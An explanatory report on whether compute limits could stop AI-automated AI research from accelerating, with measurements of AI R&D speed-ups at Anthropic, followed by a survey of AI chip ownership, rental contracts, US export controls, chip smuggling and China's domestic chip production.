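Even if spending halved in 2028, the stock of AI compute would grow about fivefold over those four years. Data centres would keep running the chips they already had, and rental prices would probably fall as owners competed for customers. Chipmakers, lenders and cloud companies that had expected prices to stay high would lose the most. Developers with enough cash could rent compute cheaply, so a crash could slow the growth of the total supply while making it easier for some of them to start a very large training run.

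## Whether AI that does AI research would be held back by compute

Developers can also get more out of the chips they have by improving their algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Until recently, human researchers found almost all of these improvements. If AI systems took over this work, a company could run as many AI researchers as its chips allowed, and each gain in efficiency would let it run more. Algorithms might then improve faster and faster even if the world's stock of chips stopped growing.

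Some researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Sceptics point out that AI researchers learn which ideas work by training models, so without more compute, a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

### How well researchers can replace compute

Economists have a standard formula for output that depends on two inputs, the constant-elasticity production function:

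Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies it to AI research. Y is the pace at which algorithms improve, K is compute, and L is research labour (human or AI), with each set to 1 at today's level. The weight on compute is α. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other, and equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution.

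Suppose that compute stays at 1, the weights are equal and ρ is −0.2. As labour grows, L^−0.2 shrinks, from 1 today to 0.63 with ten times the labour and 0.25 with a thousand times. With unlimited labour it disappears, leaving only the compute term:

Y = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^−5 = 32

Even an infinite number of researchers could therefore make algorithms improve at most 32 times as fast as they do today. The table gives the pace for other values.

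| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

When ρ is zero, every tenfold increase in labour speeds up progress by the same factor, and there is no ceiling. When ρ is above zero, labour and compute are substitutes, so enough researchers could make progress with no compute for experiments. They would have to work out the result of a training run in their heads. Davidson mentions this as a theoretical possibility but agrees that it isn't practical.

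The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. Raising that weight from a half to two thirds would lower the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to under 8.

A faster pace doesn't guarantee an explosion, because ideas usually get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this with a second equation:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

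A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the production function above and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in A is harder than the last, and if λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel waste some of their effort. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows with A.

If ρ is above zero, growth explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1. If ρ is exactly zero, the condition is φ + (1 − α)λ > 1. With φ at 0.4, λ at 0.8 and equal weights, the first sum is 1.2 and the second is 0.8, so growth in the same research field would explode in the first case and gradually slow down in the second. If ρ is below zero, F has a ceiling, and only a φ above 1 would produce an explosion. But with φ above 1, a fixed team of humans could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. Large temporary gains are still possible below the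 ceiling. For example, a year of progress at today's pace would take about eleven days if research ran 32 times faster.

### Epoch AI's case and Davidson's reply

Epoch AI argued, in a post that Forethought quotes, that compute would stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold. It knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it looked at other industries. A 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. That implies a ρ of about −0.43, which, with equal weights, limits the speed-up to about fivefold. Davidson was told that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to maximum speed-ups of roughly 2 to 100 times.

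Davidson doubts that these estimates carry over to AI research. Most come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

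The value of ρ also depends on the length of time considered. Over decades, economies behave as if ρ were close to zero, possibly because people invent ways of working that suit whichever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments, stop failures early and choose better ideas.

Davidson's most important reply is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a way to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter, and that these need more compute as the runs grow. Davidson responds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute for a decade, so the number of such experiments the world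 could run has fallen, yet algorithms have kept improving.

That objection is weaker than it looks. A company runs experiments on its own chips, and the leading companies' compute has grown faster than the world's, so the number of large experiments they run may not have fallen. They also hired many more researchers. This history is evidence against a strict bottleneck, but it is consistent with a moderately negative ρ.

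Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Much of this rests on his judgement that a ceiling below tenfold is implausible, which he bases on conversations with AI researchers rather than data.

### Two answers from the same four companies

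Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 yearly observations. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so they used the amount of compute that companies added per employee to estimate how readily companies swap one for the other.

Using raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes ρ about 0.6 and the inputs easy to substitute for each other. Using the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, they estimated −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

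The same behaviour can give both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose compute halves in price relative to wages and a company triples its compute per researcher. The company has responded more than proportionally, with an elasticity of ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6. Now suppose its largest training run also grew tenfold. An experiment at a fixed fraction of that size costs five times as much as before relative to wages, and the company can run only 0.3 times as many per researcher. Measured in experiments, the elasticity is ln 0.3 ÷ ln 0.2, or about 0.75, which makes the inputs complements.

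The choice therefore depends on whether small experiments predict results in large models. Whitfill and Wu don't settle this, and their data are thin. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many wages come from job adverts and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also assume that research compute was always one third of training compute, but Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which suggests that research used far more compute than training. A wrong but constant ratio wouldn't change the estimates, but if the ratio shifted over the decade, both could be wrong, and the one based on experiments badly so.

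### Algorithms that need scale

Even if AI researchers could run all the experiments they wanted, their discoveries might be of little use without larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) studied pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach's team found algorithms improved efficiency about 1.5-fold a year in small runs and 2.5-fold in the largest. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of about 8-fold and 98-fold. Much of what looks like pure algorithmic progress therefore appeared only because developers were also making training runs larger.

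Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If both start at 1 and AI researchers make the algorithms 100 times better, capability stays at 1 because compute hasn't changed. If compute then doubles, capability rises to 4. In this case, a company could have excellent algorithms and still have to wait for chips.

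However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their employers wanted large runs. If hardware stopped growing, companies would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as some academic groups already do. We can't tell from the history how much they would find, because leading companies have never had to work for long with a fixed amount of compute.

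### When progress would feed itself

Cunningham and colleagues also ask how strongly AI would have to boost AI research for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. They multiply three quantities: the return to research effort, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on capability. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating.

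They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They estimate the first quantity at about 1 and the third at 6.5. The second must then be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the calculation is very rough and that the effect of each point has probably been growing.

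AI systems that do research could also run out of ideas before they run out of compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept improving the training, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain.

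In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) separates how strongly AI improvements feed back into AI research from the hardware needed to use the results. His model has a reproduction number, like an epidemic's, equal to the research gain that each improvement passes on to the next generation of AI divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. In the simplest version of the model, adding compute makes each cycle more productive but doesn't change the number.

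The length of a cycle limits how fast gains can grow. With a reproduction number of 2 and a cycle of six months, a small gain can at most double every six months, however much research the company does in between. Hardware affects the length of a cycle because training and testing a new model take time.

Burtsev also considers physical headroom, the compute available when software reaches human level divided by the compute that software needs to run. He assumes that superhuman AI needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI. With eight times the necessary compute at the start, hardware never delays progress in his main scenario. With twice as much, it delays the step from human-level to superhuman AI, and with three quarters of the necessary compute, it also delays human-level AI. These values are illustrative. He also assumes that effective compute grows by less than 30% a year. The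 real stock of chips has grown much faster, so the delays would be shorter if that growth continued.

### What companies measured in 2026

Early measurements of AI's effect on research were inconsistent. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that newer models sped up software developers, although models from early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, warned that its randomised trial was no longer reliable, partly because some developers withheld work they expected AI to speed up. By August, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, was weighing estimates of AI's effect that ranged from 1.04–1.2 times in METR's trial to 4 times in a survey of Anthropic staff. METR (2026) had already judged an earlier Anthropic survey weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and lack of detail.

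The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and tracked Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the index's yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29 after October 2025, which is 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

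Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so progress on less well-defined work may be slower.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the extra pace by October 2026, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year. Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's own public estimate was slightly lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator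 in the private version.

To double the pace at which AI capability improves through software alone, AI must speed up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments and labour matter equally and ρ is zero, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must rise 4- to 9-fold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the necessary increase at about tenfold today. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

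If both figures are right, compute is already holding back AI researchers, since about ten times the labour has only doubled the overall pace. But a tenfold increase in labour is too small to show whether the pace has a ceiling. In the table above, that increase gives a pace of 2.8 when ρ is −0.2 and 3.2 when ρ is zero, a difference well within METR's margin of error.

Anthropic's compute wasn't fixed during this period either. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. He models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. To make progress 2.5 times as fast, labour would have to rise more than fivefold if compute were fixed, but only 2.5-fold if compute rose by the same factor. Allowing for the growth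 in compute, he estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

His argument is based on incentives rather than Anthropic's accounts, but the company did rent a lot of extra compute in 2026, including all of Colossus 1. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out his explanation, because experiments have a separate compute budget. AIs that do research also need chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

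The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier after METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this by November below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

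Several of the forecasting methods simply extend recent trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. Those trends developed while compute was growing quickly. The forecasts may well be right about 2027, when companies will have far more chips than today, but they don't show what AI systems doing research could achieve on fixed hardware.

METR's figures also allow a rough check against Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. With equal weights and ρ at zero, ten times the labour means about 3.2 times the research effort. If a point on Anthropic's index is worth about as much as one on the public index, that gain came over 29 points, or about 4% per point. The rate would reach the 15% threshold only if the whole gain had come in the last eight points, which took Anthropic three or four months. The acceleration is therefore probably not self-sustaining yet, though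 a recent jump in AI's usefulness could have changed that.

### Experiments that could settle the question

The most direct test would be for a company to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the number of AI agents instead of human staff. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

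The experiment would need large differences between teams. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling labour speeds up progress 1.40-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 1.41-fold if ρ is zero, and no realistic experiment could detect that difference. Cutting a team's compute to a hundredth would slow progress to 6% of its normal pace if ρ is −0.2 and 10% if ρ is zero. This difference is easier to detect, and cutting compute would also free up chips.

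A second kind of experiment would test whether discoveries made in small training runs still work in large ones. Researchers could develop methods using a thousandth of the compute used to train a leading model, then try each method with 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much compute. If the ranking of methods stayed the same, companies could run a thousand small experiments with the compute needed for one large one, and Whitfill and Wu's estimate based on raw compute would be more believable. Only a few companies could afford the largest runs in this test.

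Companies could also publish more of the data they already have. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute and how much of their research is done by AI. Several years of these figures would show whether research compute increased before each acceleration, as Tadepalli's argument implies.

A short trial might still overstate how much limited compute slows research. A team that suddenly loses 99% of its chips will at first work much as it did before, and might need months to learn how to get by with small experiments. AI systems doing the research might adapt faster than people, so companies would need to repeat the trial as their models improve.

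## Who owns and rents AI chips, and who is barred from buying them

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They rent out much of what they own, and several of the companies that train leading models own few chips themselves. A developer therefore needs a supplier that will sell or rent chips to it, and a Chinese developer also has to deal with US export law.

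### Owners and users

At the end of 2025, Google owned the largest fleet of AI chips, roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of the world total. According to Epoch AI, Google gives about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and runs Gemini for companies. The other half goes to Google DeepMind, which trains Gemini, and to other uses such as recommendation systems. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents and used many of them to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

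The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that the five largest US developers used in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Mostly rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Mostly rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's own fleet, plus some rented |
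| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own data centres |

Developers rarely disclose which chips they use. Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) start from power capacity or spending, and the ranges come from running each calculation many times with different assumptions. The OpenAI estimate is firmer than most because the company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. The range for DeepMind is so wide that DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI or less than Anthropic.

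The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the chips running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and about half if it takes six. The estimates exclude the chips that Microsoft and other cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers. Including them would add roughly 25% to each company's total.

Developers also rent from their competitors. Google supplies Anthropic with chips while selling a rival model, and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, rents data-centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

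### How contracts decide who can train

A developer that rents chips still has to commit large sums years ahead. Large customers of CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in Nvidia GPUs, usually sign up for two to five years, pay 15–25% of the contract's value in advance, and must pay whether or not they use the chips, according to its 2025 share prospectus. CoreWeave then borrows against these contracts to buy the GPUs, so it needs customers that lenders trust.

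OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of the price. The company reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud compute in 2025, while its fleet grew from about 0.39 million to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If the fleet grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 0.9 million, and the price was

$16 billion ÷ (0.9 million × 8,760 hours) ≈ $2 per H100-equivalent per hour

At that price, renting 100,000 H100-equivalents for a 90-day training run would cost about $430 million. A three-year contract for the same chips would cost $5.3 billion, and a 20% deposit would require about $1 billion upfront. A new company might raise enough for the run and still be unable to sign the contract. It would also need compute for experiments in addition to the run.

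OpenAI and Anthropic fund these commitments with money from investors and customers. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic reportedly doubled its spending from $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. Its deal with xAI is worth up to $15 billion a year. That would be $5.70 per hour for each H100-equivalent if the deal covered only the roughly 300,000 in Colossus 1, but it also includes part of Colossus 2, so the true price is lower. Epoch AI still suspects that Anthropic is paying well above the usual rate to get chips quickly.

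Buyers with enough money can't always get chips, because when demand exceeds supply, Nvidia mostly decides how many each customer gets instead of raising prices until enough buyers drop out. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that it tries to allocate fairly and avoids sending chips to customers whose data centres aren't ready. That practice favours companies that already have buildings and power. Google and Amazon depend less on Nvidia because they design their own accelerators, though they still have to compete for TSMC's wafers and for memory.

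Some members of Congress backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required US chip companies to offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China and some other countries. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Biotech, Investments Are on Track to Face New US Curbs* (2025) reports that negotiators left the act out of the defence bill in December 2025. Nvidia had lobbied against it, with White House support.

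### What is left for universities and small companies

A university can rent chips, though far fewer than it would need to train a leading model. At $2 an hour per chip, a research group with $100,000 could rent 64 H100s for about a month. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/7,000 of Grok 4's training compute. Small customers usually pay more per hour than OpenAI, and they are the first to lose access when a large customer reserves a whole site.

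Public supercomputers are larger, but many groups share them. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. That is about 0.3% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of that year. If one team used all the chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could do about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the compute used to train GPT-4. OpenAI finished that training run in 2022.

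Universities and small companies therefore mostly adapt models that others have trained and released, or study small ones. This research can be useful, but they can't check for themselves whether a result holds at the scale of the largest training runs. Leading companies can check this, but they often keep what they find private.

### Which chips need an export licence

The United States controls AI chip exports by requiring licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, reviews the applications. For some chips it applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses nearly every request. For others it judges each application separately.

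BIS classifies chips mainly by their total processing performance:

total processing performance = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The calculation uses whichever number format gives the highest result and excludes "sparse" speeds. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Multiplying by the number of bits stops a manufacturer from changing the score just by quoting speed in a different format.

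The first rule, in October 2022, applied to chips with a score of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. BIS removed the link-speed test a year later, so both chips needed licences.

The 2023 rule also added performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the processor die in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have replaced one banned chip with several small ones just below the limit. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. At that density, a score of 2,400 would have made it subject to control. The H20 calculates at about a seventh of the H100's speed, so it is poor for training, but it is good for generating text because it has more memory bandwidth, which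 the rule did not limit.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts fast AI chips with fast links, and the tools for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | BIS drops the link test and adds performance density |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which would require licences for most of the world |
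| April 2025 | The Trump administration blocks the H20 |
| May 2025 | The administration stops enforcing the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The administration allows H20 sales again |
| January 2026 | BIS opens case-by-case review for the H200 |
| May 2026 | BIS states that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too |

The last change closed a gap that the Trump administration had created by accident. David Feith, one of its former national security officials, described the gap in Senate testimony (Feith (2026)). The Biden administration had moved the restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into the Diffusion Rule, and the Trump administration then stopped enforcing that rule without replacing it. For months, Chinese companies could apparently buy servers full of Blackwell chips in Malaysia or Singapore, though not in China.

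### The H200 exception

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, and AMD its MI325X, to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* put this into effect in January 2026 by moving license applications for these and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that chips must have a processing score below 21,000 to qualify. The H200 scores about 15,800 and the MI325X about 20,900. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 scores about 36,000 and Rubin 140,000, so both remain barred.

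According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the exporter must certify that the United States has enough supply, that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips, and that the exporter has checked its customers and any remote users. The rule also caps the volume of each product sold to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

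The testing requirement helps the government collect its fee. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they have to enter the United States for testing, where the government charges a 25% import tariff on them. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that license applications to ship chips to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial.

China had not received any H200s by April 2026, according to Feith. US rules were one reason, but the Chinese government also held back purchases. Lawfare reports that the government approved some imports while restricting others. Feith suggests that some officials wanted Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips and that others hoped for Blackwells.

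### Limits on memory and chipmaking tools

China could escape the controls on finished chips by making its own, so the United States also restricts the parts and machines China would need. The 2024 memory rule covers stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that carry more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which includes every kind of HBM now in production. Each stack in a B300 carries about 1,000 gigabytes per second on 121 square millimetres, about four times the limit.

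Export rules for chipmaking tools depend on both the machine and the factory that will use it. American companies and citizens need a licence to supply or service equipment for Chinese fabs that make advanced processors or memory. The Netherlands and Japan added their own restrictions in 2023. ASML now also needs Dutch licences to sell China the more advanced of its older, non-EUV machines.

Feith calls these controls loose. American toolmakers can still ship some equipment from factories abroad, and Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China many tools, parts and repairs that American companies can't. BIS can also put individual companies on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from selling them controlled goods without a licence. A listed company can avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary. BIS wrote a rule in 2025 to extend them automatically to any company at least half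 owned by a listed one, but the administration shelved it after China threatened to retaliate.

### The three measures in the 2027 defence bill

Congress is close to writing some of these limits into law. On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It contains three measures on chips, according to the Reuters article *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The table also shows how the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on earlier versions, according to Lawfare and the conservative group American Compass.

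| Measure | What it would do | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, and give Congress power over exports of advanced chips | 42–2 |
| Chip Security Act | Require businesses to track their AI chips abroad | 42–0 |
| MATCH Act | Push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking tools to China | 36–8 |

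Negotiators weakened at least two of the measures. Senator Banks's office (2026) posted a July report that the chip ban had been shortened from two years to 18 months. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the MATCH Act was weaker than the original version. He thought it would still stop companies from using US technology in several important tools that they can now sell to China. The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

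As of 9 December the bill was not yet law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The White House had opposed the three measures as recently as August, according to Semafor. Support in Congress grew in early December, after senators asked Huang whether Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally.

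The 18-month ban would change little at first, because the administration already refuses to let Blackwells into China. It would mainly stop the president from allowing them in as part of a trade deal. If the bill became law in December 2026, the ban would last until at least mid-2028. Licences for remote access could matter sooner, since Chinese companies can now legally rent chips abroad that they can't import.

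### How many restricted chips reach China

Feith cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of about 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total compute, which would then have been about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 10% of the world's 20 million. The figures for China exclude chips that Chinese companies rent or own elsewhere.

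CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites a different figure, over a million downgraded Nvidia chips that reached China through grey markets. This is a poor measure of smuggling because Nvidia designed its downgraded chips for China and could sell them there legally for much of the period.

Prosecutors have brought several large cases, which courts have yet to decide. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of Super Micro, one of Nvidia's largest customers, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through Malaysia. At about $30,000 per chip, that would buy at most 83,000 H100s, or an eighth of the median estimate. A more recent indictment alleges that Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer based in Singapore, helped divert AI technology to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

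Smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support, and a buyer can't easily gather 100,000 of them on one site. But the chips can still run experiments or serve users. CSIS points out that BIS has too few staff to follow chips through chains of resellers. The Chip Security Act would shift part of that job to manufacturers by requiring them to check where their chips are.

### What China can make itself

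Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000–160,000 Nvidia B300s (155,000–400,000 H100s) in 2026, about 1–2% of the 6.9 million B300-equivalents expected from US companies. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, is still slower than the H100. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and Feith expects them to be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

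SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures Huawei's processors. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more dies. It doesn't publish its output of advanced wafers, but Huawei needs fairly few. Huawei's Ascend 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100, so making 400,000 H100-equivalents in a year would take 500,000 of these chips. Each chip has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and a wafer has room for about 80 dies. Even if only 30% of the dies worked, a wafer would supply 12 chips, and SMIC would need about 42,000 wafers, which a large fab can process in a month or two.

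Memory is probably the tighter limit. CXMT, China's main maker of DRAM, has only recently begun to produce HBM. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated CXMT could make about 2 million stacks in 2026. Each Huawei 910C needs eight stacks, so that would be enough for 250,000 chips. They would equal about 80,000 B300s, towards the low end of the Institute for Progress's range. Huawei could make more chips while its stock of foreign memory from before the 2024 rule lasted.

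CSIS reports allegations that Huawei also obtained more than 2 million processor dies from TSMC through front companies. That would be enough for about a million 910Cs, more than twice the upper estimate of what Huawei can make in 2026. Some of China's apparent progress in chip manufacturing may therefore have come from Taiwan, and Huawei can't get more dies this way if TSMC has stopped the trade. Feith warns that a gap in the export rules may still let Chinese companies order advanced chips from TSMC or Samsung.

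### How close Chinese models have come

Chinese AI models are much closer to their American counterparts than Chinese chips are. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best US models by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

A rough calculation shows how a country with a tenth of the compute can stay only seven months behind. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, matching a model seven months later takes about half the original compute. For Grok 4, that would be 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which about 85,000 H100-equivalents could supply in 90 days at 40% utilisation. China had roughly 2 million at the end of 2025. If leading runs were five times as large a year later, matching them after the same lag would take about 425,000 H100-equivalents,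 a fifth of that stock. Many companies share the stock, so a single developer would find it hard to gather that many chips.

This suggests that the controls will affect Chinese models more as training runs grow. They probably already reduce the number of experiments Chinese developers can run and the number of users they can serve. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called the shortage of advanced chips their main constraint.

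The calculation assumes that Chinese developers learn of new algorithms as quickly as American ones. They invent many themselves, but they also have shortcuts such as distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Feith accuses Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. CSIS attributes DeepSeek's success partly to chips it bought before the bans and to smuggled ones, and concludes that controls can delay Chinese developers but not stop them.

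### The argument over selling

Supporters of tight controls see compute as the one important input to AI in which the United States has a large lead. China has skilled engineers, plenty of electricity and a government willing to spend. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told Congress that China's lack of advanced chips is the "central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI. Supporters also cite military uses and cyberattacks, and argue that a government shouldn't let companies arm its main rival.

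According to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025), Nvidia and Trump administration officials argue that selling chips to China benefits American security if it makes Chinese companies depend on American technology instead of Huawei's. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have a reason to keep buying them, and the revenue pays for Nvidia's research. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Some also think China will soon make good chips anyway, so the United States may as well earn the money.

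China's embassy in Washington objected to the controls on different grounds, accusing the United States of turning trade and science into weapons and calling for free-trade rules (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

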